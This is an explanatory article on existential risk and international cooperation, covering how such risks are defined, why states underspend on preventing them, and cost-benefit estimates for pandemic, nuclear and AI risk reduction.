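# International cooperation on existential risk

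## What is an existential risk, and why does it cross borders?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential. A full-scale nuclear war might pose one, and so might an artificial intelligence (AI) that its makers cannot control. International cooperation on existential risk means governments trying to reduce these risks together, through treaties, shared institutions and looser understandings.

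In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified risks by scope and severity. Scope is the size of the group at risk, which can be one person, a region or distinct group, the whole world, many generations, or almost all future generations. Severity ranges from imperceptible through endurable to crushing, by which Bostrom means death or a permanent and drastic fall in quality of life. For example, a stolen car is a personal and endurable harm, while a genocide is local and crushing. Existential risks are those whose harm would be crushing and would fall on almost every future generation. Probability is a separate dimension, so a risk can be existential and still very unlikely.

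The Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017), a report by a group of mostly Oxford-based researchers with funding from Finland's foreign ministry, cuts the grid down to nine cells and puts existential risks in the bottom right:

| Scope | Damaging | Catastrophic | Fatal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | Broken arm | Paralysis after a car crash | Death |
| Local | More regional air pollution | Severe regional epidemic | Genocide of an entire nation |
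| Global | Ozone layer depletion | Global warming of 6 °C | Human extinction by asteroid |

Extinction is the clearest case of existential catastrophe, but not the only one. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, discussed the problems with a definition based on extinction alone. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, so only early extinction can count as a catastrophe. Some outcomes that leave survivors also seem about as bad, such as a nuclear war after which advanced civilisation never returns, or a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world. But if the definition includes these outcomes, nobody in the first years of a world dictatorship could be sure that an existential catastrophe had happened, because nobody could be sure that the regime would last.

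*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that the grid excludes genocide from the existential category by definition, because genocide strikes one people and not the whole species. This is a fair description of the grid, and the exclusion matters because Bostrom uses the grid to rank risks as well as sort them. He holds that, at equal probability, a risk is more serious the closer it is to the existential corner.

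### Global catastrophic risks and their thresholds

Existential risks are the most extreme global catastrophic risks. Researchers have not agreed on how severe a risk must be to count as a global catastrophic one. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review for the UN's disaster-reduction office, collects the competing definitions. An early and widely used one, from Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, sets the threshold at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of economic loss. The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish non-profit, raised it in 2016 to the loss of 10% of the world's population. In 2022, Luke Kemp and colleagues proposed 25%, together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food supply, to separate unprecedented disasters from those humanity has already been through.

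These thresholds are far apart, since 10% of today's population is more than 800 million people. Sundaram and Mani give estimates of COVID-19 deaths ranging from about 7 million to as many as 20 million, so the pandemic may have passed the 10 million threshold, but it fell far short of 10%. Even at the highest estimate of 100 million deaths, the 1918 influenza killed only 5.4% of the people then alive. Sundaram and Mani count the Black Death among the few events that reached the 10% threshold.

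They call the figures arbitrary but still adopt 10%, as does *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024). The US Congress used no numbers in its Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which refers to events that would significantly harm or set back human civilisation at the global scale, in the wording reproduced by AEI, a Washington think tank. The Act also reserves "existential risk" for human extinction, which excludes the cases that concern Greaves, where humanity survives in a ruined state, so two officials can use the same words to mean different disasters.

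### The main candidates

The Global Priorities Project surveyed the leading candidates and how each might end in catastrophe:

- Nuclear war would probably not kill everyone through blast, fire and radiation. The larger danger is nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and crops fail. In one model an exchange of 4,000 weapons cools the planet by about 8 °C and makes it impossible to grow food for four to five years, though modellers disagree about how much smoke would reach the upper atmosphere.
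- Engineered pandemics would come from pathogens that people had altered. In nature a germ that kills its hosts quickly tends to spread less, and biotechnology might remove that limit. In 2017 the project judged a pathogen capable of ending humanity close to impossible to make, but noted that the cost of the technology was falling fast.
- Extreme climate change means warming far beyond the likeliest range, which is itself very unlikely to cause extinction. At 11–12 °C most of the planet would become uninhabitable. Lesser warming could still bring on conflict.
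- Solar geoengineering, or solar radiation management (SRM), would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight back into space, for example with particles in the stratosphere. If a thick veil of particles were hiding a great deal of warming and the spraying stopped for more than a few months, temperatures would shoot up.
- AI could become an existential risk if developers built a system that surpassed people at every relevant intellectual task before they knew how to make it behave as intended. Short of that, it could help people build other dangerous technologies or upset the balance between rival states.
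- Lasting global totalitarianism would destroy humanity's prospects without killing everyone. Past totalitarian states fell chiefly because they managed succession badly and faced freer, more successful competitors. A regime that ruled the whole world would have no competitors, and modern surveillance would help it to hold on.
- Asteroids and comets 1.5 km across would probably kill a tenth of the world's people, and the toll approaches everyone at 10 km. Objects of the larger size arrive about once in 100 million years, and NASA believes that astronomers have found all the asteroids that big.
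- Supervolcanoes could cool the planet by 3–5 °C for several years. Many people might starve, but extinction seems unlikely except perhaps from eruptions about ten times larger, which some experts expect once in 30 million years.
- Unknown risks deserve a place because the list keeps growing. In 1900 few people could have foreseen nuclear weapons or engineered pandemics.

Congress named six of the nine in its 2022 Act and left out SRM, totalitarianism and the unknowns.

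### Natural and human-caused risks

Most researchers in the field think that the human-caused entries on this list outweigh the natural ones. The evidence for half of this argument, that natural risk is low, is fairly solid. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) starts from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If all natural causes, known and unknown, together carry a constant yearly extinction rate μ, the chance of surviving for t years is e^(−μt). With a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting 200,000 years would be about one in a million; with a risk of 1 in 87,000, it would be one in ten. The paper concludes that the true yearly risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000, which are roughly 0.7% and 0.1% per century. If the record of the whole genus *Homo*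 counts, about two million years, the probable ceiling falls to 1 in 870,000 a year.

Survivorship bias could distort these estimates. Only a species that has survived can examine its own record, so a long record might reflect luck. The three researchers modelled this bias and found that it raises their upper limits on extinction risk by less than a factor of two if the ability to do science arises by chance at a steady rate. In that case, a species at high risk of extinction would have had to develop science early, and would therefore see only a short history behind it. The record would be uninformative only if science could not have arisen until humans had existed for nearly 200,000 years, which the researchers consider implausible.

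A second limit seems more serious. The calculation covers only dangers that have stayed constant or shrunk, and it concerns the survival of the species. Because early humans had no global civilisation, two hundred thousand years of human survival offer little reassurance about dangers that spread through global connections. Sundaram and Mani describe work on volcanic "pinch points", places where a moderate eruption could cut shipping lanes and submarine cables and so spread a regional disaster around the world.

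The other half of the argument, the size of the human-caused risks, has much weaker support. The record of living with nuclear weapons is short, and there is no record for technologies that do not yet exist. In a 2015 lecture at Cambridge, *Will We Cause Our Own Extinction?*, Ord said that the fossil record gives a rough upper bound on the risk from natural causes, but that it is very hard to set an upper or a lower bound on the risk from human ones. His later book, *The Precipice* (2020), nonetheless gives personal estimates for the coming century: 1 in 6 for an existential catastrophe of any kind, with 1 in 10 for AI that does not share human aims and 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics. Bostrom reports that totals of 10–20% are fairly typical among those who have studied the question, and that they rely heavily on subjective judgement.

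Readers can accept the ranking without accepting these numbers. If Ord's total were a hundred times too high, the correct figure would be about 0.17%, still a little above the likely ceiling for natural extinction. The comparison is loose, since his figure includes catastrophes that leave survivors. Some volcanologists object to the neglect of natural hazards. Michael Cassidy and Lara Mani put the chance of a civilisation-threatening eruption this century as high as 1 in 6, while Ord's figure for volcanoes is 1 in 10,000. Both could be right, because Ord is estimating the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by an eruption, not the chance of the eruption itself.

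### Why one state cannot contain them

Some of these disasters would begin with a decision in one country and do most of their damage elsewhere. Some models suggest that even a regional war with 100 nuclear weapons would put two billion people at risk of starvation, most of them in countries not involved in the war, although the Global Priorities Project warns that this may be too pessimistic. After a much larger exchange of 4,000 weapons, the model leaves some survivors in parts of Australia and New Zealand, in a very precarious position. Distance and neutrality therefore help a little. A government can store food and watch its ports, but it cannot control another government's arsenal, laboratory rules or power stations, and a single state could begin SRM over the objections of the rest. No state would be to blame for an asteroid impact, but the dust would still spread across borders.

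Economists have terms for this situation, which a street lamp can illustrate. If one household on a dark lane pays for a lamp, it cannot stop neighbours who didn't pay from using the light, and one person's use leaves no less for others. Those two features make the light a public good. The neighbours' benefit is also an externality, meaning an effect on people who had no part in the decision. Externalities can be harmful, as when the lamp shines into somebody's bedroom. A neighbour who could contribute but prefers to enjoy the light for nothing is free riding.

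A global public good has the same two features worldwide. The Global Priorities Project counts reducing existential risk as one, because when one country makes a catastrophe less likely, all countries benefit, including those that contributed nothing. People not yet born would benefit too, so reducing existential risk is also an intergenerational public good.

### What states can promise one another

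A local council could settle the matter on the lane by charging every household for the lamp. No authority has that power over states. Under international law, each state has the right to decide which agreements it joins, so governments must negotiate to get each other to contribute.

States' strongest instrument is the treaty, a written agreement that creates legal duties for the states that consent to it, usually by ratification. A state that declines to join has no duties under it, and many treaties let members withdraw after giving notice. However, if states generally come to accept a treaty's rule as law, it can also bind states that never signed. Rhodes and Kemp give the example of the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war and now applies to every state as customary law.

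A declaration is weaker than a treaty. It records a shared view or intention but is not legally binding, so states can often agree on one faster. Governments may still cite it against each other later or build a treaty on it.

A state that consents to a treaty may still not comply with it. Rhodes and Kemp found that the institutions covering global catastrophic hazards often lack clear means of enforcement, and that no central body has the power to foresee such risks or coordinate responses to them. The United Nations collects dues from its member states, which agreed to pay them when they joined, but it cannot tax citizens or companies.

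Two UN bodies matter most here. The General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, can debate any of these risks and adopt resolutions, but these are recommendations except on the UN's own budget and internal affairs. The fifteen-member Security Council can impose sanctions or authorise force when it finds a threat to international peace, and all member states must carry out its decisions. Any of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto such a decision, and all five have nuclear weapons.

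## Why would governments spend too little on preventing existential risks?

Economists expect governments to spend too little on global public goods, and Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), one of the first papers on the subject, applied this point to human extinction. Later writers added reasons that have little to do with relations between states. Andrew Leigh, an economist and member of the Australian government, lists several in *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a Giblin Lecture published by the Australian Treasury. Besides the public-good problem, he argues that future generations are absent from politics, dangerous technology brings greater rewards than safeguards, the probabilities are uncertain, and voters seldom reward prevention. Research on how people judge rare events and large numbers suggests a further cause.

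A government spends too little on prevention if another dollar would bring more than a dollar of benefit, counting everyone who benefits. It can spend far too little by this measure and still serve its own citizens sensibly.

### Sharing the benefit with other countries

Suppose that spending X billion dollars on prevention brings the world a benefit worth 100√X billion dollars. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured such a curve. Each extra billion helps less than the one before, because the cheapest and most useful precautions come first. The marginal benefit, meaning the benefit of one more billion, is 50/√X. The world does best by spending until the marginal benefit falls to 1, at X = 2,500, where the total benefit is 5,000, twice the cost.

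Now let ten equal countries decide separately. Each receives a tenth of the benefit of any spending, wherever it happens, but bears the full cost of its own. It stops when its own share of the marginal benefit equals the marginal cost:

s × 50/√X = 1, so X = 2,500 × s²

Here s is the country's share of the benefit and X is total spending by all countries. With s = 0.1, X comes to 25 billion, or 1% of the best level. Once spending reaches that amount, no country gains by adding another billion, whoever paid for the first 25.

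All ten countries know they would do better if each paid 250. Each would then receive 500 and come out 250 ahead, compared with about 48 if they split the 25 equally. But if the other nine have already paid, the tenth can pay nothing and still receive about 474, so it does better by free riding.

A country that receives a quarter of the world's benefit would spend more, about 156, on its own. Smaller countries would then have no reason to add anything, since the total would already be above the point where they would stop. Even so, 156 is only 6% of the best level.

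These results depend on how the benefit of prevention changes with spending. If prevention were a single project that cost 10 billion dollars and was worth 1,000 billion to the world, a country that received a tenth of the benefit would gain 100 billion, so it would be better off even if it paid for the whole project. Free riding is therefore a weaker explanation for underspending on risks that one country's effort is enough to prevent.

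### People who are not yet born

The Global Priorities Project describes a second kind of free riding, across time, in which the present generation benefits from doing nothing and later generations suffer the consequences. Governments can bargain with one another, each offering to pay if the others do, but future people have nothing to offer in return. Leigh writes that they cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance or sue for damages, so their interests count only as far as living people care about them.

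Suppose that in the example only a fifth of the benefit goes to people alive today. Ten equal countries that count only the living would each consider just a fiftieth of the world's benefit and would stop at a total of 1.

| Who decides, and whose benefit counts | Share of the benefit | Total spending ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| The whole world, living and unborn | 1 | 2,500 |
| One country with a quarter of the benefit, living and unborn | 0.25 | 156 |
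| The whole world, living only | 0.2 | 100 |
| Ten equal countries, living and unborn | 0.1 | 25 |
| Ten equal countries, living only | 0.02 | 1 |

With these numbers, failure to cooperate does more harm than neglect of the unborn. Countries that cooperated perfectly but cared only for the living would reach 100, compared with 25 for countries that cared about the unborn but acted alone. Neglect of the unborn does more harm if the living receive less than a tenth of the benefit, which is easy to believe if humanity has a long future. Leigh cites one estimate that a billion billion people might yet live for every person who has lived.

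Whether this counts as a failure depends on how we value future lives. On the total view, adding happy people makes the world better, so extinction destroys something of enormous value. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist lose nothing. Leigh acknowledges that the intergenerational argument works only for those who give future lives some weight. Shulman and Thornley, in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*, doubt that this argument can guide a democracy, because many citizens reject its premise and because it could justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now. If they are right, a government that spends 100 in the example may be doing what its voters want.

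Ordinary budgeting methods further reduce the weight given to future benefits. Economists commonly discount later benefits by 3 to 5% a year, which is reasonable for income in a growing economy. Leigh points out that applying a 5% rate to lives would make Christopher Columbus's life worth more than those of all eight billion people alive today combined.

Governments do sometimes take distant generations into account. The Global Priorities Project notes that they have considered periods of up to a million years when assessing how to store nuclear waste. But greater concern for the future would not always make the world safer, because it also raises the stakes of a contest over who will shape that future. When only the United States had nuclear weapons, some scientists argued for a preventive war, partly because they feared lasting totalitarian rule.

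### Dangerous capability and defensive capacity

Governments and companies also pay for the technologies that create the danger, and Leigh argues that they put too much into these and too little into safeguards. He treats the probability of extinction, p, as the result of two stocks:

p = p(A, D)

The probability rises with A, the stock of dangerous capability, and falls with D, the stock of defensive capacity. In biology, A includes easier pathogen design and cheaper DNA synthesis, while D includes rapid diagnostics, disease surveillance and vaccine methods that scientists can quickly adapt to a new germ. In AI, A includes more powerful and autonomous systems, while D includes testing, monitoring and research on making systems pursue the aims people intend.

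Mitigation effort, M, can work through either stock:

dp/dM = (∂p/∂A)(∂A/∂M) + (∂p/∂D)(∂D/∂M)

The part containing A is the change in extinction risk from holding back dangerous capability, and the part containing D is the change from building defences. Both are negative when mitigation works.

Private rewards favour building more powerful technology over developing safeguards. A company that builds a more capable product earns the profits, and a state that builds a better weapon gains an advantage over its rivals. Much of the benefit of a safeguard, however, goes to competitors and later generations, who pay nothing for it. Economists call this an innovation externality. A larger safety budget may therefore not be enough, because a country can double its spending on safeguards and still end up in more danger if technological power grows faster.

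Dangerous capabilities can also be cheap to acquire. Leigh describes researchers who made horsepox, a close relative of smallpox, by ordering DNA fragments and assembling them. The work took about six months and cost around $100,000. A disease surveillance system that could detect every such virus would cost far more.

The framework simplifies a good deal. Leigh observes that the two stocks overlap, since better biological modelling helps people design both vaccines and pathogens. Growth in A can also provide resources for growth in D. He cites a working paper by Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner in which new technology raises risk directly but also gives society more resources for protection, so faster growth can either raise or lower the chance of extinction.

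Governments often correct other externalities by regulating industries that endanger their own citizens, as the US did with the Clean Air Act. They have less reason to correct this imbalance by holding back a technology if they expect a rival state to develop it anyway. The innovation externality then becomes an international problem too, because each state gains more from its own restraint when the others also hold back.

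### Dangers that give no warning

Leigh contrasts extinction risks with house fires. About one house in 300 catches fire each year, and insurers can use that figure to set premiums, while cities can use it to decide how many firefighters to hire. Estimates of extinction risks rest on thin evidence, models and expert judgement, and the true probability of extinction may be higher than the official estimate. For some dangers, nobody can give a meaningful probability at all, which economists call Knightian uncertainty.

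Uncertainty about a risk does not by itself explain underspending, because a government could just as easily overestimate the risk and spend too much on it. An explanation also needs a reason why officials would lean towards inaction when they do not know the odds.

Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, has offered one explanation, which begins with the tragedy of the commons, in which each user of a shared pasture or fishery takes too much and all of them suffer. In a 2005 review of Richard Posner's book *Catastrophe*, Wiener pointed out that societies often escape this outcome. As the resource becomes scarce, prices rise, people notice, and they agree on limits and punish those who break them. Posner, a US appeals judge and legal scholar, was concerned with more sudden disasters, such as an asteroid strike, abrupt climate change or an attack with an engineered germ. These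 might come without the growing scarcity that prompts a response. Posner thought that people were psychologically and politically disinclined to take them seriously.

Wiener called this problem the "tragedy of the uncommons" and developed the idea in *The tragedy of the uncommons* (2016). He argues that the best reason to act early against rare catastrophes is that people cannot learn from experience of them, rather than that the risks are uncertain. Bostrom had made a related point in 2002. People learned to manage fires, epidemics and wars by trial and error, over many disasters that left survivors, but nobody would be left to learn from an extinction.

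An official who wanted to spend more on preventing risks from new technologies might not know which office should receive the money. The Global Priorities Project notes that few existing rules or institutions apply to dangers such as engineered pandemics and solar geoengineering, and that it is unclear what new ones should look like. Governments were in a similar position when nuclear weapons first appeared.

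Some hesitation is reasonable, though, so low spending on a particular danger is not always a sign of neglect. Wiener's review raises two difficulties with guarding against unlikely catastrophes. First, the number of imaginable disasters grows without limit as one accepts lower probabilities, and no government can prepare for all of them. Second, precautions can cause catastrophes themselves. For example, an attempt to deflect an asteroid might break it into several pieces that are more likely to hit the Earth.

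Lack of experience explains underspending on some risks better than on others. It fits a first encounter with uncontrollable AI, but it does not fit pandemics well, or climate change, since signs of warming have been visible for decades.

### Prevention wins few votes

Before COVID-19, governments had seen outbreaks of SARS, H1N1 influenza, MERS, Ebola and Zika, which Leigh calls warning shots. Yet in early 2020 many rich countries lacked enough protective equipment, testing capacity and plans for a surge of patients. Once the virus arrived, it made sense to spend around 4% of GDP on limiting deaths, according to a figure Leigh takes from the economist Charles Jones.

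Leigh attributes this pattern to how little political credit prevention earns. When a preventive policy succeeds, nothing happens, and a minister cannot easily show that it prevented a disaster. A crisis response is visible and earns gratitude. The political scientist Daniel Drezner also argues that politicians can hardly ever claim credit for a preventive policy, because voters reward leaders who handle a crisis well but rarely ask what would have happened without the policy. He adds that very few organisations have prevention as their main purpose.

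There is good evidence that voters give governments too little reason to prepare for ordinary disasters. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that voters in US presidential elections rewarded the president's party for relief spending but not for preparedness spending. They also estimated that a dollar of preparedness saved about 15 dollars of later damage. Preventing an existential catastrophe should win even fewer votes, because it has never happened, whereas floods and hurricanes recur often enough for voters to compare how well different governments prepared.

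Leigh also notes that a single voter has almost no influence over global dangers and so gains little from studying them. The MIT Press Reader's *How Populism Imperils the Planet* argues that the growth of populist politics has made it harder to focus on catastrophic risk, and that nearly all climate deniers are populists. Such inattention could weaken prevention even in a country that received all the benefits of its own spending.

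Penalties are also a weak deterrent. Wiener lists "underdeterrence" among the political forces behind neglect. Companies and officials usually take care partly because they fear lawsuits, bankruptcy or losing the next election. A large enough catastrophe might leave no courts or elections to hold them accountable.

### The birds in the oil ponds

Governments may neglect existential risks partly because of how people think. One possible cause is the availability heuristic, which is judging a danger's seriousness by how easily examples come to mind. Nobody remembers a human extinction, so the danger seems remote. Wiener calls this the unavailability heuristic. Bostrom suggested a simpler cause, that people dislike thinking about a depressing subject.

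Another possible reason is scope neglect, in which people's concern does not grow with the number of victims. The standard evidence is a 1992 study by William Desvousges and colleagues, who asked three groups of people how much they would pay to save different numbers of birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. The Global Priorities Project reports that the groups offered an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000, and $88 to save 200,000. A hundredfold increase in the number of birds raised the average offer by only a tenth. If voters think about human deaths in the same way, they will treat a disaster that kills everyone much like one that kills a million people.

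Other economists have criticised the study. Michael Hanemann (1994), in *Valuing the Environment Through Contingent Valuation*, noted that the researchers had briefly interviewed people in shopping malls. They also told people what share of the bird population was at stake: much less than 1% in the smallest case, less than 1% in the middle one and about 2% in the largest. Someone who thought about shares would have seen three small losses and could sensibly have offered similar sums. Richard Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, reviewed later surveys of this kind and found that in most of them people offered more for larger benefits. However, a survey can pass this test even if people offer only slightly more for a much larger benefit.

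If Hanemann is right that people respond to the share of a population that is lost, they should find extinction especially alarming, because that share is 100%. The bird study would then give little reason to think that people would confuse extinction with a smaller disaster.

It is also unclear whether people generally underrate rare dangers. Wiener's review cites research by Paul Slovic, Elke Weber and others finding that people sometimes ignore routine risks and exaggerate rare ones they dread. Wiener's later article suggests that people may exaggerate some rare dangers and underrate others, since the public worries more than experts about dangers it has experienced or can easily picture, but less than experts about catastrophes that have never happened. Experts may worry more about these catastrophes partly because people who already fear extinction are more likely to make a career of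 studying it.

### Testing the explanations

Free riding is the best known of these explanations, and it fits small countries well. A state with 1% of the world's benefit has almost no selfish reason to pay for global safety. Free riding fits the United States less well, since the country produces roughly a quarter of the world's output and has hundreds of millions of citizens to protect. In the worked example, a country with a quarter of the benefit would spend 156. If it spent only 10, free riding could explain the gap between 156 and 2,500, but not the missing 146, which would be worth spending to protect its own citizens. Leigh cites estimates by Jones suggesting that people's interest in their own survival could justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year on AI risk alone. If these estimates are even roughly right, much of the underspending in the largest countries has to be explained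 by political and cognitive causes.

COVID-19 also suggests that low political rewards are a more likely explanation than free riding or lack of experience. Many rich countries ran short of masks and tests, even though stocks of these mainly protect the country that buys them, so a government could not expect to free ride on another country's supply. Lack of experience is a weak explanation because of the warnings of the previous two decades.

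States also pay for some global public goods without much trouble. The United States has funded a search for large asteroids even though every country benefits and the danger is tiny. This suggests that free riding is not a universal obstacle and that people can take an unfamiliar catastrophe seriously. Asteroids are an easier case than engineered pandemics and AI because astronomers can estimate how often they strike, the search is cheap, and no industry loses money from it. But governments have managed harder cases too. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and nearly every state joined although, as the Global Priorities Project stresses, no central body could enforce it and many of the benefits would go to later generations.

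Knowing which cause matters most would help governments choose a remedy. A treaty can address free riding by making one state's payment conditional on the payments of others. It would do much less to raise spending by a government whose voters see no point in prevention, and that government might not ratify the treaty.

Comparing spending within a single country would help test whether free riding is the main problem. If it is, we would expect governments to fund hospital capacity and food reserves adequately, because these protect their own people, and to neglect things like global disease surveillance. If they neglect both, the main cause is domestic. Comparing countries would help too. In the worked example, a state with twice the share of the benefit is willing to spend four times as much, so larger states should devote a larger share of their income to prevention. States that free ride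 should also spend more when others make firm offers to match their spending.

Researchers could test whether public attention drives spending by looking at when budgets change. If spending jumps after a near miss or a frightening outbreak that barely changed the estimated risk, then falls while the risk stays the same, memory and publicity are probably driving it. To separate voters' mistakes from their values, researchers could give people clear information about a danger and see whether they then support more spending. People who had underestimated the risk should change their minds, while people who understood it but care less about future generations should not. To test the effect of political incentives, researchers could compare elected ministers with officials who do not face elections. If both neglect prevention equally, pressure from voters does not explain the neglect.

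## How much would prevention be worth, and how much is spent?

Governments put a money value on preventing deaths when they decide whether to improve a road or tighten a pollution limit. Several economists and philosophers have applied the same method to catastrophes that could kill almost everyone, and most conclude that governments should spend far more on prevention. Their answers depend heavily on how large the risk is and how much of it a given sum would remove, and nobody has measured either.

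### Pricing a small risk of death

The usual measure is the value of a statistical life, which is the sum people will pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of that cut. If 10,000 people will each pay $1,000 to lower their risk by 1 in 10,000, they together pay $10 million to save one life on average. Economists estimate these sums by asking people, or by observing which jobs they take and what they buy. The US Department of Transportation used a value of $11.8 million for 2021, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

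Suppose a country of 330 million people adopts a policy that lowers the chance of everyone there dying by 0.1 percentage points. On average, the policy saves 330,000 lives. At $10 million per life, that is worth $3.3 trillion, or $10,000 per inhabitant, even though the catastrophe would probably not have happened without the policy.

The method becomes less reliable as the risk grows. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, points out that if a life is valued at $10 million, an average American should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than the US's annual output per person of about $85,000. People could still pay this over many years, since it protects the rest of their lives. But avoiding a 50% risk would imply a payment of $5 million, which very few people could ever make.

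### A cost-benefit test for the United States

Shulman and Thornley did this kind of calculation for the US government. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and they take their probabilities for the next 100 years mainly from Ord: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three dangers are independent, the chance of at least one is about 17%, or 1.85% per decade at a constant rate. With fewer than 9 billion people alive, each person would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in such an event. After adjusting for people who will die of other causes first, they estimate that an average American has about a 1% chance of dying this way within ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

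The 5% figure for nuclear war is probably too high, because many full-scale nuclear wars would kill fewer than 5 billion people. Ord's figures for AI and pandemics are probably too low for this purpose, because they leave out disasters from which humanity would recover. Excluding nuclear war from the estimate lowers the ten-year risk only to about 1.35%.

Next, Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures:

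- For pandemics, they want better protective equipment, prototype vaccines for the most threatening families of viruses, safer laboratories, and an observatory that would look for new pathogens in wastewater.
- For nuclear war, they want the United States to take its long-range missiles off hair-trigger alert, to strengthen international inspections, and to keep AI out of the systems that command nuclear weapons.
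- For AI, they want public money for research on making systems do what people intend and on understanding how they work.

They project that the package would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and would lower the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. The value of that reduction follows in four steps:

1. Each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points, which is 5/9 of 0.1.
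2. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the government pays at the start and the benefit comes only after ten years, a discount rate of 7% a year reduces the value to $646 billion.

The package therefore passes a cost-benefit test, even if the government counts only Americans alive in 2023, who would receive about 79% of the life-years saved, worth roughly $510 billion. Shulman and Thornley think a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that reduction, a life valued at $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost. This estimate leaves out smaller catastrophes and the lives of foreigners.

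The assumed 0.1-point reduction in risk is the weak point. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a large number of worlds that match everything we know about ours. They claim that the package would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of these worlds, which they call a low bar. On their cautious assumptions, the package breaks even if it lowers the ten-year risk by about 0.06 points, from 1.85% to 1.79%. No trial or past programme shows that $400 billion could achieve this, though it is easy to believe.

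More measures are worth paying for when countries cooperate. On the same cautious assumptions, spending $1 trillion to cut the risk by 0.1 points would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the bill.

### A model that gives 16% of GDP, 8% or nothing

Jones asked what share of its income a society should spend on reducing the risk from AI alone. In his model, people divide their income between consumption and safety for one period, ten years in the main version. At the end of the period an extinction risk either strikes or passes for good. People care only about their own lives. The best level of spending satisfies

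s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here s is the share of income spent on safety and δ is the extinction risk. V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. If a life is worth $10 million, V is about 180 years of average US consumption. If δ is 1% and η is 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%, so people should spend a little under 2% of their income on safety.

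The full model gives larger estimates. Its baseline keeps the 1% risk and assumes that money can remove at most half of it, and that spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best level falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5% and rises to 23.2% if it is 2%.

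Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing the risk from between 0 and 2% and the removable share from between 0 and 100%. The best spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. Leigh's Giblin Lecture, published by the Australian Treasury, gives the baseline as "above 8 per cent", which matches this average and not the 15.8% of the single baseline case. Spending at least 1% of GDP a year was best in 65% of the simulations, and spending nothing was best in 33%. These percentages depend on the ranges Jones chose, so they do not mean that large spending has a 65% chance of being right.

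The margin is also fairly thin, despite the large totals. By Jones's approximation, the first dollar of safety spending in the baseline brings about three dollars in benefits. If spending were a fifth as effective, or if the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the first dollar would bring less than a dollar in benefits and the best amount to spend would be zero. Jones supports the scale of his results by pointing to the 4% of GDP spent on COVID-19, when the mortality risk was about 0.3%, but he concedes there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

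The model has a single representative decision-maker, so it leaves out free riding. Its percentages describe what a society would choose if it could act as one.

### Biological extinction

In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) compared the cost of preventing human extinction by disease with the cost of preventing smaller biological attacks. They used a World Bank estimate that bringing every country's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards would cost $1.9–3.4 billion a year for five years. From this they estimated that a century of protection would cost about $250 billion. They assumed that this spending would reduce deaths from ordinary biological attacks by 20%, but the risk of extinction by only 1%, since anybody trying to end humanity would probably design a pathogen to defeat medical defences.

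The cost of saving one life-year is then C / (N × L × R), where C is the $250 billion, N the number of such events expected in a century, L the life-years lost in each, and R the share of the risk removed. For extinction they set L at 10^16, roughly the total for a population of 10 billion that lasts as long as a typical mammal species.

"Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity" estimates the chance of human extinction from a biological catastrophe within a century in three ways. The first uses an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford, where the median participant put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.05% from a natural pandemic and 2% from an engineered one. The second starts with a published estimate of how often research on dangerous viruses might cause a pandemic, and assumes that one such pandemic in 10,000 would end humanity. The third extends the pattern of deaths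 in past wars and terrorist attacks to events that kill more than 5 billion people.

| Basis of the estimate | Chance of extinction per century | Cost per life-year, all future people counted | Cost per life-year, 5% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference survey | 0.05–2% | $0.13–5 | $1,300–52,000 |
| Research on dangerous viruses | 0.00016–0.008% | $31–1,600 | $330,000–16 million |
| Past wars and terrorism | 0.005–0.014% | $18–50 | $190,000–500,000 |

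If all future people count equally, prevention is very cost-effective on every estimate. With a 5% discount rate, which removes nearly all the value of distant generations, only the survey gives costs below the $100,000 per year of healthy life that rich countries commonly accept in health care. But the survey is the least reliable of the three sources, as Millett and Snyder-Beattie acknowledge, because the organisers did not correct for who chose to answer or test how well the participants could estimate probabilities.

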